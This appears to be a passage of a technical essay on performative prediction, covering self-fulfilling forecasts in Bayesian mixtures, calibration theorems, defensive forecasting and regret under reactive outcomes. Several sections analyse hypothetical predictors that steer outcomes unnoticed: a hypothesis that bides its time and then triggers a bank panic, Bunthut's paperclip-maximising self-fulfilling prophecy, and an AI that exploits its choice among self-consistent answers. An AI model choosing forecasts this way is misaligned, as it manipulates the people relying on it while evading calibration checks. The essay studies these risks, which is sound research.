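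Where a mixture settles depends on which hypotheses it contains. If it contains only the forecasts 0.1 and 0.9, weight moves on average toward 0.9 when the announcement is above about 0.52, because a run is then more likely than not. An announcement of 0.56 therefore favors 0.9, although retraining from 0.56 would lower the forecast to 0.1. If a third hypothesis forecasts 0.6 and has nearly all the weight, the mixture can stay at 0.6, where that hypothesis gains 0.311 nats a round relative to the 0.9 hypothesis and 0.751 relative to the 0.1 hypothesis.

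So a forecast that is unstable under retraining can be stable in a mixture, as long as the mixture has finitely many hypotheses and one of them makes exactly that forecast. If the hypotheses cover every probability from 0 to 1, a small drift in either direction always favors a hypothesis slightly above or below 0.6. The mixture then follows the observed frequency of runs and behaves like a slow version of retraining.

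### A predictor that learns only frequencies

Kosoy's 2019 sketch of a proof, written in reply to John_Maxwell, concerns a mixture of this second kind. The predictor states one outcome, A or B, drawn at random according to its current probabilities. Kosoy chose this format with long outputs in mind, such as the text of a future inauguration speech. Nobody can list a probability for every possible text, and the most probable text would be very atypical.

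When the predictor states A, A happens with probability 0.99, and when it states B, B always happens. Every hypothesis treats the rounds as independent draws with some fixed chance of A, so none allows the prediction to affect the outcome. The prior gives positive probability to every interval of possible values for that chance. Kosoy claims that the predictor converges to always stating B.

The proof needs only one step, applied repeatedly. Suppose that in the long run the predictor states B in at least a fraction f of rounds. B happens in all of those rounds and in 1 percent of the others, so the long-run frequency of B is at least

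f′ = f + 0.01(1 − f)

which is greater than f whenever f is less than 1. The predictor learns frequencies, so it will come to state B in at least a fraction f′ of rounds. The same step then applies to f′, and each repetition removes 1 percent of the remaining gap. No fraction below 1 can be the limit.

If the predictor gives A probability m, the chance of A is φ(m) = 0.99m, so the only self-consistent forecast is 0. All the hypotheses wrongly treat the world as a series of independent draws, but the hypothesis that A never happens fits the eventual data perfectly.

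But convergence is extremely slow. A predictor that starts with a uniform prior gives A a probability of (number of As so far + 1) / (number of rounds so far + 2). This begins at 0.5, and after a million rounds its expected value is still about 0.44. Halving this expected value takes roughly 2^100 times as many rounds as have passed. The result describes a limit that no real predictor would approach, unless one prediction is much more self-fulfilling than the other. If predicting A made A happen only half the time, halving the expected value would take four times as many rounds.

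Predictors like the one in Kosoy's example do not always drift toward certainty. That one approaches B only because stating B never fails. Suppose instead that stating B, like stating A, fails 1 percent of the time. Then φ(m) = 0.01 + 0.98m, and the only self-consistent forecast is 0.5. The predictor slowly approaches this even split, where the outcome is hardest for its hypotheses to predict, even though always stating A or always stating B would make the outcome 99 percent predictable.

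### When every forecast comes true

If neither prediction ever fails, then φ(m) = m and every forecast is correct once announced. The expected weight of hypothesis i after the next round is then

Σ m(y) × w_i p_i(y) / m(y) = w_i Σ p_i(y) = w_i

The true chance of each outcome is m(y), which cancels the m(y) in the denominator of Bayes' rule. So each weight may rise or fall, but its expected next value equals its present value. This makes each weight a martingale, and by a standard theorem, a martingale that stays between 0 and 1 converges.

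If each hypothesis always forecasts a fixed probability, and these probabilities all differ, the weights can settle only with one hypothesis at 1 and the rest at 0. This is because, while two hypotheses both have nonzero weight, every outcome multiplies the ratio of their weights by a factor other than 1. The expected final weight of each hypothesis equals its starting weight, so hypothesis i ends with weight 1 with probability w_i, its starting weight.

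Suppose a mixture starts with a weight of 0.6 on a forecast of 0.5, 0.3 on a forecast of 0.9 and 0.1 on a forecast of 0.1. In this world it has a 60 percent chance of ending at 0.5, where even the best forecaster loses 0.693 nats a round. It has a 30 percent chance of ending at 0.9, which is harmful if the event is a bank failure. Neither the entropy of the outcome nor the harm it causes affects these probabilities. A program that always forecasts the announcement has its weight multiplied by m/m = 1 every round, so its weight never changes.

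A lone forecaster maximizing its score would behave very differently here: it would announce either 0 or 1 and incur no loss. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* uses this world to show how strong that incentive is. The proof adds a slight pull on every outcome toward one chosen probability, which becomes the only self-consistent forecast. If the pull is weak enough, the forecaster still scores better by announcing a different probability.

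A mixture can reach a harmful self-fulfilling forecast and stay there, but Bayes' rule does not select the most predictable of the self-fulfilling forecasts or favor one for being harmful. Which forecast the mixture reaches depends on the starting weights, luck and the response function. This is a weaker assurance than the argument about free riders seemed to offer, because a panic can ruin depositors even if it starts by accident.

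### Wrong models that fit their own data

Economists study the same kind of trap. In *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, Esponda and Pouzo (2014) consider someone whose candidate models of the world may all be wrong. A way of behaving is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if it is the best choice under some belief confined to the models with the smallest relative entropy from the data that the behavior produces. They prove that if behavior converges, it converges to such an equilibrium.

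Esponda and Pouzo also explain why they could not rely on the usual martingale theorem. It guarantees that a Bayesian's beliefs converge if the data follow the Bayesian's own prior, but not if the prior excludes the truth. When φ(m) = m, the theorem applies however wrong the hypotheses are, because the data follow the mixture's forecasts.

For a mixture, the announcement takes the place of behavior. An announcement is at an equilibrium if every hypothesis that still has weight is as close, in relative entropy, to the chances it produces as any hypothesis in the mixture. A self-consistent forecast meets this condition if one hypothesis makes it and has all the weight. But an incorrect announcement can also meet the condition.

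The shaky bank, with φ(m) = 0.1 + 0.8m, has only one self-consistent forecast, 0.5. Suppose the mixture contains only two hypotheses, forecasting 0.1 and 0.9. If the second has nearly all the weight, the bank fails with probability 0.82. That is much closer to 0.9 than to 0.1, so the second hypothesis gains about 1.41 nats a round on the first and keeps its weight. By symmetry, the mixture can also settle at 0.1, where the bank fails with probability 0.18. Both forecasts are off by 0.08, but each produces data that favor it over the only alternative. A free rider forecasting 0.82 would gain weight against the 0.9 forecast and unsettle that equilibrium, but a free rider could not gain weight at an equilibrium where the announced forecast is correct.

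Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2020), in *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning*, describe a case where a wrong model fits its own data perfectly. Each period a seller produces one or two units, and then a competitor sees this choice and also produces one or two. If the seller produces one unit, the competitor produces two with probability 2/3. If the seller produces two, this probability falls to 1/3. The seller earns a(4.5 − a − y), where a is the seller's output and y the competitor's. But the seller believes that the competitor chooses without seeing the seller's output. The paper's term for this mistake is "causation neglect".

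| Seller's usual output | Competitor's average output | Seller's average earnings | What the seller expects from switching | What switching would really earn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One unit | 1.67 | 1.83 | 1.67 | 2.33 |
| Two units | 1.33 | 2.33 | 2.17 | 1.83 |

A seller who usually produces one unit sees a competitor who usually produces two, and concludes that the market has no room for more. Producing two units would earn 0.50 more, but the seller expects it to earn 0.17 less. The seller's estimate of the competitor's behavior matches the data exactly, and will continue to match as long as the seller keeps acting on it. A seller who usually produces two units also has no reason to change. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that, when a learner believes outcomes don't depend on actions, any equilibrium of this robust kind has some chance of becoming permanent, given any starting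 beliefs that rule out none of the candidate models. The seller could therefore end up in either row of the table.

This is Kosoy's setup with money at stake, since here too every hypothesis treats the outcome as independent of what the learner does. Even if the seller began to consider the true model as well, a seller producing one unit could not use the data to distinguish it from the false one, because both models then give a 2/3 probability that the competitor produces two units.

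Fudenberg and Lanzani (2023), in *Which misspecifications persist?*, prove a general result of this sort. In their model, each generation fits its theories to data that the previous generation produced, and theories spread when they lead to higher earnings. Now and then a few people adopt a wider set of theories. An equilibrium can survive the arrival of any wider set that doesn't explain the existing data better. It can therefore survive all of them if people already hold a theory that matches everything their own actions let them see. Similarly, a free rider facing a self-fulfilling forecast may understand far more than the hypothesis that made the forecast and still be unable to predict any better.

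The parallel with mixtures is incomplete because theories in this model spread according to how much their holders earn, whereas a mixture weights hypotheses by how well they fit the data. In one of Fudenberg and Lanzani's examples, people choose an effort of 3, 4 or 5 under a progressive income tax, and 4 is best. People who think the tax rate is constant choose 5. A few who allow for a rising rate explain the data better, but they overestimate the rise, choose 3 and earn even less. Their theory dies out, though a mixture would have given it more weight. *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (2025) studies a similar evolutionary question for strategic interactions, where people's success with a theory depends on how others play. Similarly, a forecast of 0.9 about the bank with the 0.55 threshold succeeds only if it has enough weight.

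### Would a predictor look for such forecasts?

None of the hypotheses discussed so far has had to search for a self-fulfilling forecast. A program that did search for one could choose among several correct forecasts without losing accuracy, so it matters how likely such programs are, which was the main question in the debate that followed Demski's parable of the Predict-O-Matic.

John_Maxwell called a learning algorithm a "dualist" if it treats data about itself like data about anything else. Its model of the world may include a machine that makes accurate predictions, but the model doesn't identify that machine as the algorithm itself. If the algorithm decides that the machine's next prediction matters to the question at hand, working out that prediction in detail would require simulating a machine that is simulating a machine, and so on without end. In practice, it would have to use a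 rough description of the machine. John_Maxwell added that a predictor cannot use its own answer as an input while still computing it, so checking whether the answer would still be correct once announced takes a separate step.

Demski accepted that the predictor's answer isn't available to it in advance, but thought the predictor might often be able to estimate it well, since it can learn about its own behavior from past data. In Demski's example of a person who asks the machine what they will do, a good predictor might predict which pattern the two would settle into and "jump ahead" to it. Much of the convergence would then happen inside the computation, even though no part of the program was designed to find fixed points. Demski thought this haphazard process would give much weaker guarantees than an actual search for fixed points, but that there was no sharp distinction between the two.

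John_Maxwell's follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, adds some similar routes. In one, the operators keep asking the same question, and each time the machine takes into account its last answer and people's likely reaction to it, until the answer stops changing. In another, the machine underestimates its own computing power and simulates a weaker copy of itself, which simulates a still weaker copy, and so on down to one that crashes. The copy just above the one that crashes predicts what will happen if there is no forecast, the next copy up predicts what will happen given that prediction, and so on up to the original machine.

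Both processes amount to repeatedly replacing m with φ(m), as retraining does. Suppose the newspaper's bank has a 0.5 chance of a run when there is no forecast. The lowest working copy then outputs 0.5, and ten further layers bring the answer to 0.116. If the chance with no forecast were 0.7, ten further layers would bring the answer to 0.880. A machine can reach a self-fulfilling forecast this way without comparing it with the others, and which one it reaches depends on where the chain begins.

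Hubinger disagreed with John_Maxwell's starting point. He argued that a predictor that models the world well enough to include itself would store much of the same information twice, in the machinery that makes its predictions and in its model of the predictor. Training tends to favor simple models, and it is simpler to use the same machinery for both. A model that does this has in effect identified the predictor in the world with itself. John_Maxwell replied that a learning algorithm does not automatically have knowledge of its own workings, just as people do not understand neuroscience merely because they have brains. Hubinger answered that the model needs information only about how it makes predictions, which it already contains, and the two did not reach agreement.

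Hubinger's point is weaker for a mixture than for a single trained model. People hear the weighted average of all the hypotheses' forecasts, so a program that used its own prediction method to model the announcement would get it wrong unless it already had nearly all the weight. A program with less weight would also have to model the other hypotheses, which would make it longer.

John_Maxwell offered $100 to the first commenter who could explain crisply enough how a dualist predictor might go wrong, and Bunthut won it, with $10 of interest. In Bunthut's scenario, the predictor has a crude belief about a metal box on somebody's desk and doesn't realize that it is the box. It believes that the box makes whichever self-fulfilling prophecy leads to the most paperclips. The box's owner asks how likely their digital records are to survive for a hundred years. That depends on how hard the owner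 works to protect them, which depends on the probability the box gives. Less secure records lead to more use of paper, and so to more paperclips, so the predictor concludes that the box will give the lowest self-fulfilling probability. That probability would turn out to be correct, so the predictor gives it as its answer.

This avoids the problem of endless simulation, because the predictor needs only a rough description of the box. The description is accurate because the predictor acts on it. Bunthut's example doesn't explain how the predictor came to hold such an odd belief, but it shows that no later evidence would count against the belief, since every answer it produces comes true.

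In a mixture, the belief would be one hypothesis among many, and it would need enough weight to change the announcement. A rival hypothesis, that the box always gives the highest self-fulfilling probability, would be equally accurate if it had that weight instead. Bayesian updating doesn't favor either one, so which one gains that weight depends on their starting weights and their accuracy on other questions.

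A program could forecast 0.5 for the bank with the 0.55 threshold while its weight is below 0.125, and 0.9 once its weight is higher. Until it switches, it scores the same as the other hypotheses on this question, but it can gain weight by predicting rain or share prices well. When it switches to 0.9, the panic begins and it gains 0.368 nats a round on every hypothesis that still forecasts 0.5. The manipulators that used up a lead by making false forecasts had a limited number of rounds before they lost their influence, but this program has no such limit because it never makes a wrong forecast.

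## Calibration when outcomes respond to the forecast

The usual check on a forecaster is calibration, and a program whose forecasts always come true would pass it. A forecaster is calibrated if events it gives a 30 percent probability happen about 30 percent of the time, and likewise for every other probability. An outsider can check this from the forecasts and outcomes alone.

The check catches some manipulation. When the manipulator in the bank example has nearly all the weight, the mixture forecasts failure with probability 0.9, and 82 percent of the banks fail. After about 90 forecasts, that 8-point gap is twice its standard error. This kind of manipulation therefore could not last if Bayesian mixtures always became calibrated, and a theorem from 1982 seems to imply that they do.

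### Why a Bayesian expects to be calibrated

In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid (1982) considered a weather forecaster who updates by Bayes' rule and announces each day the probability of rain tomorrow. An examiner picks some of the days to check, choosing each one before its outcome. For example, the examiner may pick only days with a forecast near 0.3, or only days that follow a rainy one. Dawid proved that if the examiner picks infinitely many days, the forecaster must believe with probability 1 that the gap between the average forecast for those days and the share that are rainy will shrink to zero.

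The proof treats the forecaster's errors like winnings in a fair game. Let y be 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, and let m be the forecast. Since m is the forecaster's own probability of rain, the forecaster expects y − m to average zero, whatever has happened so far. Such errors average out to zero in the long run, even if we count only days selected in advance.

The theorem also covers mixtures, but "with probability 1" refers to the forecaster's own probabilities. In a comment printed with the article, Joseph Kadane noted that someone who is sure of rain on every odd-numbered day and dry weather on every even-numbered day has consistent beliefs. That person is also certain of being calibrated, but will probably be wrong within days.

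The result troubled Dawid because a forecaster with a long record of errors must still give zero probability to being miscalibrated in the long run, and cannot correct new forecasts for those errors without abandoning Bayes' rule. The conflict would disappear if some set of starting beliefs produced calibrated forecasts for every possible sequence of outcomes, which Dawid thought "doubtful, although not impossible".

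### Outcomes that contradict every forecast

Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, ruled it out in a single page by letting the chance of rain depend on the forecast:

φ(m) = m + 0.5 if m ≤ 0.5, and 1 − m if m > 0.5

Suppose no forecast equals the chance of rain it produces. For example, a forecast of 0.3 makes the chance 0.8, and a forecast of 0.7 makes it 0.3. Then the frequency of rain after any forecast the Bayesian keeps repeating will not match that forecast.

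Dawid's published reply used an even simpler rule, in which the event happens exactly when its forecast is below one half. *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* (Belot 2013) shows that the sequences on which a given forecaster is miscalibrated are typical in a topological sense. Suppose two players take turns extending a sequence of outcomes, each adding as many as they like. Whatever the first player does, the second can add outcomes that contradict the forecasts until the average error on low forecasts, or on high ones, exceeds 0.25, and can do so again on every later turn. The result concerns which sequences are possible, so it gives no reason to expect real weather to follow such a sequence, but people who respond to forecasts may well produce one.

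Suppose a regulator rescues every bank whose announced probability of failure is at least 0.5, and every other bank fails. A mixture starts with equal weights on two hypotheses, one that always forecasts 0.1 and one that always forecasts 0.9. It announces 0.5, so the regulator rescues the first bank. The weight of the 0.1 hypothesis rises to 0.9, so the next announcement is 0.18 and that bank fails. The weights are then equal again and the cycle repeats forever, so the banks given a 0.5 probability of failure all survive and those given 0.18 all fail.

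The outcomes alternate, so anyone outside the mixture could predict them. A program inside the mixture that predicted the alternation would gain weight until its forecasts pushed the mixture's announced probability across 0.5, which would break the pattern.

### The hypothesis that convergence requires

Dawid's article also gives a condition under which a Bayesian really will be calibrated. If the data come from one of the models the forecaster considers, then under mild conditions the forecasts approach the true chances. For a mixture, the dominance property gives a bound on the total error. Let M be the mixture, μ the process that really generates the outcomes, and w_μ the starting weight of a hypothesis that forecasts exactly as μ does. In log score, M never falls more than ln(1/w_μ) behind this hypothesis. Averaging over the sequences that μ produces and splitting the total into rounds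 gives

Σ E KL(μ||M) ≤ ln(1/w_μ)

Each term on the left is the mixture's expected loss from inaccuracy in one round. If w_μ is one in a thousand, these losses add up to at most 6.9 nats over all rounds, so at most 690 rounds can have an expected loss of 0.01 nats or more.

The bound assumes realizability, meaning that the mixture contains μ. When outcomes respond to the announcement, the true chance in each round is φ(m), so a hypothesis that matches μ must account for the mixture's own effect on outcomes, as the free rider does. If the mixture contains a free rider, the expected sum of KL(φ(m)||m) over all rounds is finite, so the announcements become nearly self-consistent.

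With the regulator, no such hypothesis can exist. Suppose a program has weight 0.2 and the other programs forecast 0.5 on average. If it forecasts certain failure, the announcement is 0.6 and the bank survives. If it forecasts certain survival, the announcement is 0.4 and the bank fails. The bound implies the same thing. Every announcement gives the actual outcome a probability of at most one half, so after ten rounds the mixture's probability for the whole sequence is at most 1/1,024. If a program with a starting weight of 1/1,000 had predicted all ten outcomes with certainty, that probability would be at least 1/1,000. So no program with at least that much starting weight can predict all ten outcomes with certainty.

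The right hypothesis may also be missing when φ is well behaved. To forecast φ(m), a program generally has to compute m, which can mean running all the other programs in the mixture. This is possible in a small mixture, though it may take a lot of computation. But no program can compute the forecasts of Solomonoff induction, so a world that responds to them may be uncomputable too. The class of hypotheses would then not include that world, even though it contains every computable forecaster.

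Realizability is sufficient for convergence but not necessary. Kosoy's frequency-learning predictor approached a self-consistent forecast even though all its hypotheses were wrong about how the world worked. But without realizability, a mixture can stay miscalibrated forever, as in the shaky bank example, where the only forecasts were 0.1 and 0.9.

### When a correct forecast exists

Oakes's rule and the regulator's have no self-consistent forecast because both jump at 0.5. Grunberg and Modigliani, and Simon, proved in 1954 that at least one exists whenever the response is continuous. For a yes-or-no event, the difference φ(m) − m is at least zero at m = 0 and at most zero at m = 1, because φ is a probability. If φ is continuous, the difference must therefore equal zero for some m from 0 to 1, and that forecast is correct. For the shaky bank, the difference falls from 0.1 to −0.1 and crosses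 zero at 0.5. With more than two outcomes, the proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem instead.

In practice, the response to a forecast often changes abruptly at some threshold. Perdomo gives the example of school counselors who provide extra help to students whose predicted probabilities fall below a cutoff. Boeken and colleagues' conditional forecasts avoid the problem in the regulator's case, because "the bank fails unless the regulator rescues it" is correct whatever anyone announces. A forecaster who has to give a single number needs another solution.

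### Random forecasts and the correction of past errors

In *Asymptotic Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (1998) treated forecasting as a game against Nature. Nature wins if the forecaster may not randomize, but with randomization there is a method that is almost sure to be calibrated in the long run, whatever the outcomes. In *Faster online calibration without randomization*, Gupta and Ramdas (2022) describe the opponent usually assumed in this work, who sees everything the forecaster does except the random draw. They prove that, in general, the calibration error after T rounds cannot shrink faster than 1/√T.

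This assumption matters for public forecasts. Depositors read the number after the forecaster has drawn it, and the regulator compares that number with 0.5. Belot notes that randomizing alone makes no difference if Nature responds to the drawn forecast.

The forecaster can get around this if the examiner rounds the forecasts. Suppose the forecaster announces 0.499 or 0.501, each half the time, and the regulator lets the banks given 0.499 fail and rescues those given 0.501. An examiner who rounds to two decimals sees a forecast of 0.50 for every bank and failures in half the cases, which is perfect calibration, but would see that every forecast was badly wrong by keeping the third decimal. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008) describes methods that need only such tiny random adjustments to an otherwise deterministic forecast.

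Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2005), in *Defensive Forecasting*, showed that randomness is unnecessary if the tests are continuous. They imagine a skeptic who bets against the forecaster, and who gets rich if the forecasts are systematically wrong. Before each forecast, the skeptic announces a stake S(p) for every possible forecast p. When the forecaster has announced p and the outcome y is 1 or 0, the skeptic gains

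S(p) × (y − p)

The stake S(p) must be a continuous function of p. If S(p) = 0 for some p, the forecaster announces that p, and the skeptic can win nothing. If S is positive everywhere, the forecaster announces 1, and if it is negative everywhere, 0. In both cases the skeptic cannot gain, whatever happens. There are no other cases, because a continuous S cannot change sign without passing through zero.

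A good skeptic bets on the event wherever past forecasts were too low and against it wherever they were too high. One version of the method, called K29, adds up all past errors y − p, giving more influence to errors made at forecasts near the one under consideration. Suppose a forecaster knows nothing about the shaky bank's response function and has this record:

| Announced probability | Banks | Failures | Sum of errors |
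| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 50 | 17 | +2 |
| 0.7 | 50 | 33 | −2 |

With the weighting function e^(−10(p − p′)²), where p′ is a past forecast, the stake is

S(p) = 2e^(−10(p − 0.3)²) − 2e^(−10(p − 0.7)²)

At p = 0.4 this is about +1, so the skeptic would bet on failure, and at p = 0.6 it is about −1. It is zero at p = 0.5, so the forecaster announces 0.5, the self-consistent forecast.

Against the regulator, the same method gives 0.5, 0, 0.32, 0.53 and 0.39 if it starts at 0.5. Vovk and colleagues point out that forecasts against such an opponent must approach 0.5 if they are to satisfy ever finer continuous tests. The forecaster is still wrong every time, since each bank with a forecast just below 0.5 fails and each bank with a forecast at or above 0.5 survives, but no continuous test can separate the two groups. The same can happen to a mixture. If the mixture with forecasts of 0.1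 and 0.9 also contains a hypothesis that always forecasts 0.5, and all three start with equal weight, the third hypothesis gradually gains nearly all the weight. From the twelfth round on, every announced forecast rounds to 0.50, and every second bank fails.

*Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007) derives the random method from the continuous one by blurring the skeptic's bets. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) surveys how the same approach of correcting past mistakes produces many kinds of calibration.

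The kind of calibration matters a great deal for manipulation. A weak kind requires only that forecasts be right on average over all rounds. Vovk and colleagues show that a forecaster can achieve this by announcing 0 when past forecasts were too high in total and 1 when they were too low. With the shaky bank, such a forecaster could announce certain failure until a bank survives, which takes about ten months on average, then certain survival until a bank fails, and so on. The total error never exceeds 1. Yet each announcement pushes the bank as far as any forecast can, so 90 percent of the banks do as announced. An examiner has to look at the forecasts of 1 separately to notice that a tenth of the banks forecast to fail survived.

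Defensive forecasting can also use the advice of experts. Vovk (2007), in *Defensive forecasting for optimal prediction with expert advice*, shows that it stays as close to the best expert as a standard method of weighting experts does, and that it also works with "second-guessing" experts, whose advice depends continuously on the learner's own forecast. A free rider that forecasts 0.1 + 0.8m is an expert of this kind. A mixture containing free riders has to solve

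m = Σ w_i p_i(m)

before it can announce anything. If every p_i(m) is continuous, the crossing argument guarantees a solution. With the regulator there may be none, which is why the program with weight 0.2 could not make a correct forecast.

### Finding calibrated forecasts efficiently

Perdomo finds calibrated forecasts without knowing the response function by using methods like K29, which work for every sequence of outcomes, including sequences that respond to the forecasts. The forecaster runs such a method on n real cases and saves the forecasting rule the method used for each case. For every new case, the forecaster picks one of the n saved rules at random and announces its forecast.

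Perdomo measures calibration with a list of tests. Each test c assigns a number between −1 and 1 to every combination of a case's features and its forecast p. The forecasts pass if the average of c × (y − p), where y is the outcome, is close to zero. With a hundred continuous tests and a million cases, Perdomo's bound implies with 95 percent confidence that the average error is at most about 0.021 on every test. The outcomes' response to the forecast can jump at any point, as long as the outcomes are bounded and the forecasts do not change the features.

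For yes-or-no events and the quadratic score, Perdomo proves that forecasts that pass a suitable list of tests are also performatively stable relative to a chosen set of alternative rules. But they can be as bad as possible by the standard of performative optimality. In Perdomo's example, the event's probability is 0.01 above any forecast up to 0.5 and 0.01 below any higher forecast. Randomizing between 0.5 and a number just above it passes every continuous test in the limit, but these calibrated forecasts keep the event as unpredictable as possible. Their expected squared error is about 0.25, the worst that any announcement gets, while announcing 0 or 1 would reduce it to 0.01. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that Oesterheld and colleagues had made a very similar point.

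Stable models can be hard to find. Retraining is certain to converge if the data respond weakly enough to the model. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that when the response is slightly stronger than this limit, finding even an approximately stable model is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem that probably has no efficient solution. This is true even with a quadratic loss and a linear response.

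The two results are compatible because they concern different problems. Perdomo's forecaster predicts one number per case and may randomize, while Anagnostides and colleagues look for one fixed setting of many parameters that affect one another. For a single yes-or-no event with a continuous response, a forecaster who can measure φ could find a self-consistent forecast by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it.

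Both papers are about the end result of learning. *Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also addresses the intermediate steps. Its method repeatedly adjusts a deployed model and guarantees that the model's risk stays under control at each step, even though decisions based on its predictions change the outcomes.

### A sentence about its own price

Self-reference also arises when a reasoner assigns probabilities to mathematical statements. *Logical Induction* (2016) describes an algorithm, called a logical inductor, that assigns these probabilities before it can prove or disprove the statements. The probabilities are prices in an imaginary market, where a share in a statement pays 1 if the statement is true. The algorithm sets prices so that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

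Consider the sentence "The price of this sentence on day n is below 0.8", with a new version each day. If the price is 0.7, the sentence is true, and a trader who buys a share gains 0.3. If the price is 0.9, the sentence is false, and a trader who sells a share keeps the 0.9. Traders could make unlimited profits if either mistake were repeated forever, so the price has to approach 0.8. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) states this result for any threshold and compares such sentences to the liar paradox.

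With a threshold of 0.5, this is Dawid's rule from 1985, and the price behaves like the defensive forecasts for the regulator's banks. Again, a trader's order must vary continuously with the price, so no trader can buy at every price just below 0.8 and sell at every price just above it. If the share of these sentences that are true converges, it converges to 80 percent, so the prices are right on average although no single price is correct.

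*Logical Induction* also notes that calibration alone is a weak requirement. Someone whose 80 percent forecasts have come true too rarely can repair the record by giving 80 percent to a few things they are sure of. Logical inductors satisfy a stronger condition that rules out any bias an efficient method could detect, at least where the frequency of true sentences converges.

If the sentence is reversed to "The price of this sentence on day n is above 0.5", it is true at a price near 1 and false at a price near 0. Traders can make at most a negligible profit in either case, so the requirement that forced the first price to 0.8 allows both prices.

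### Several calibrated answers

A sufficiently fine calibration test therefore rules out lasting manipulation through inaccurate forecasts, but it can't distinguish between forecasts that are all correct once announced. For the newspaper's bank with three self-consistent forecasts, 50 announcements of 0.9 followed by 45 runs make a perfect record, as do 50 announcements of 0.1 followed by 5 runs. The errors sum to zero either way, so K29's skeptic has nothing to bet on and the method permits any next forecast. Calibration also doesn't protect against side channels. If one of a mixture's hypotheses uses the log to make share prices fall, the mixture is still calibrated when it gives each fall a probability of 99 percent and 99 percent of them happen.

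In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) regards this freedom of choice as the main danger, because a capable system could learn to use it to get outcomes it prefers. In one example, a founder asks an AI system how likely a startup is to succeed, and investors will read the answer. If the system announces 0.1 or 0.9, the chance of success becomes that number. The same is true of 0.8, but that forecast is unstable. Heitzig proposes that the system report a range of probabilities, determined by a rule fixed in advance, so that it has nothing to choose. Under a mild assumption about how people respond, one end of the range is the chance of success if the system gave no answer, and the other is the self-consistent forecast that repeated questioning would reach.

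If the startup would have a 0.5 chance without an answer, repeated questioning leads down to 0.1, so the system reports the range from 0.1 to 0.5. This leaves out 0.9, although a forecast of 0.9 would also come true. Heitzig therefore describes a wider range that must include every self-consistent forecast. Here that range is 0.1 to 0.9, and the founder would learn little from it. To calculate either range, the system also has to estimate how people would respond to every answer it might give, including answers it will never announce and so can never observe the effects of.

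## What guarantees for expert advice count and leave out

Calibration compares a forecaster's probabilities with what happened, whereas the theory of prediction with expert advice compares the forecaster's losses with those of the experts advising it. In each round, several experts announce forecasts, the forecaster (called the learner) combines them into its own, and then an outcome occurs. The learner's regret is its total loss minus that of the best single expert on the same outcomes. A learner has "no regret" if its regret per round shrinks to zero.

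The guarantees require no assumption about where the outcomes come from, so they hold even when people react to the forecasts. But following a different expert might have led to different outcomes, and regret does not measure that difference.

### Bayes' rule as a way of following experts

The standard method is exponential weights, also known as Hedge. As Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020) describe it in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, the learner multiplies each expert's weight by exp(−η × loss) after every round and then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The learning rate η sets how strongly a single loss counts. If the loss is minus the log score and η = 1, the multiplier is

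exp(ln p_i(y)) = p_i(y)

which is Bayes' rule. A Bayesian mixture is therefore a special case of exponential weights, with hypotheses as its experts.

The regret bound takes only a few lines. Suppose N experts start with equal weight. The probability that the mixture gives to a whole sequence of outcomes is the average of the probabilities that the experts give to it:

m(y_1) × … × m(y_T) = (1/N) Σ p_i(y_1) × … × p_i(y_T)

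No term in the sum is negative, so the left side is at least 1/N times any one expert's probability. Taking logarithms shows that the mixture's total loss exceeds that expert's by at most ln N, which is the dominance property for equal starting weights. Hedge has a weaker guarantee for bounded losses in general, because its bound on the excess loss grows in proportion to √(T ln N) over T rounds.

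The derivation never uses the chances of the outcomes, so the bound holds even if an opponent reads each announcement before choosing the outcome. A regulator who rescues any bank given at least a 0.5 chance of failure is such an opponent. Against that regulator, a mixture of two experts that always announce 0.1 and 0.9 alternates between announcing 0.5 and 0.18, and loses 0.693 + 1.715 = 2.408 nats over each pair of banks. Each expert also loses 2.408 nats per pair, so the regret is exactly zero after every second bank, even though the mixture's forecasts are useless.

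### Tit for tat

De Farias and Megiddo's *Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoffs for Experts Algorithms in Reactive Environments* contrasts a driver choosing a daily route with an airline setting prices. A single driver barely affects future traffic, so choosing a route is essentially a prediction problem. The airline's prices affect its competitors' future prices, so setting them also involves control.

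The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows what can go wrong for a learner in the airline's position. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose the opponent plays tit for tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the learner's previous move. The learner has two experts, one that always recommends cooperation and one that always recommends defection.

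Defecting would have earned more in every round, 5 points instead of 3 if the opponent cooperated and 1 instead of 0 if the opponent defected, so the expert that recommends defection keeps gaining weight. If Hedge counts points as negative losses and uses η = 0.1, the odds in favor of defection grow by a factor of at least e^5 ≈ 148 in 50 rounds. The learner ends up almost always defecting and earns about 1 point a round, although steady cooperation would have earned 3. De Farias and Megiddo note in *How to Combine Expert (and Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment?* (2003) that earlier experts algorithms all converge to this non-cooperative play.

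Over 100 rounds, the totals are:

| Learner's play | Points earned | Best expert on the opponent's actual moves | Regret | Shortfall against cooperating throughout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always cooperate | 300 | 500 | 200 | 0 |
| Always defect | 104 | 104 | 0 | 196 |

The 500 points in the top row are fictitious, because the learner could have earned them only by defecting 100 times against an opponent who kept cooperating.

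De Farias and Megiddo's remedy is to follow one expert for several rounds in a row and record the average reward over those rounds. Suppose the learner alternates between the two experts in phases of n rounds. A cooperating phase earns 0 points in the first round, because the opponent is still copying the last defection, and 3 points in each later round. A defecting phase earns 5 points in the first round and 1 point in each later round. The averages are (3n − 3)/n and (n + 4)/n, so cooperation looks better only if the phases last at least four rounds.

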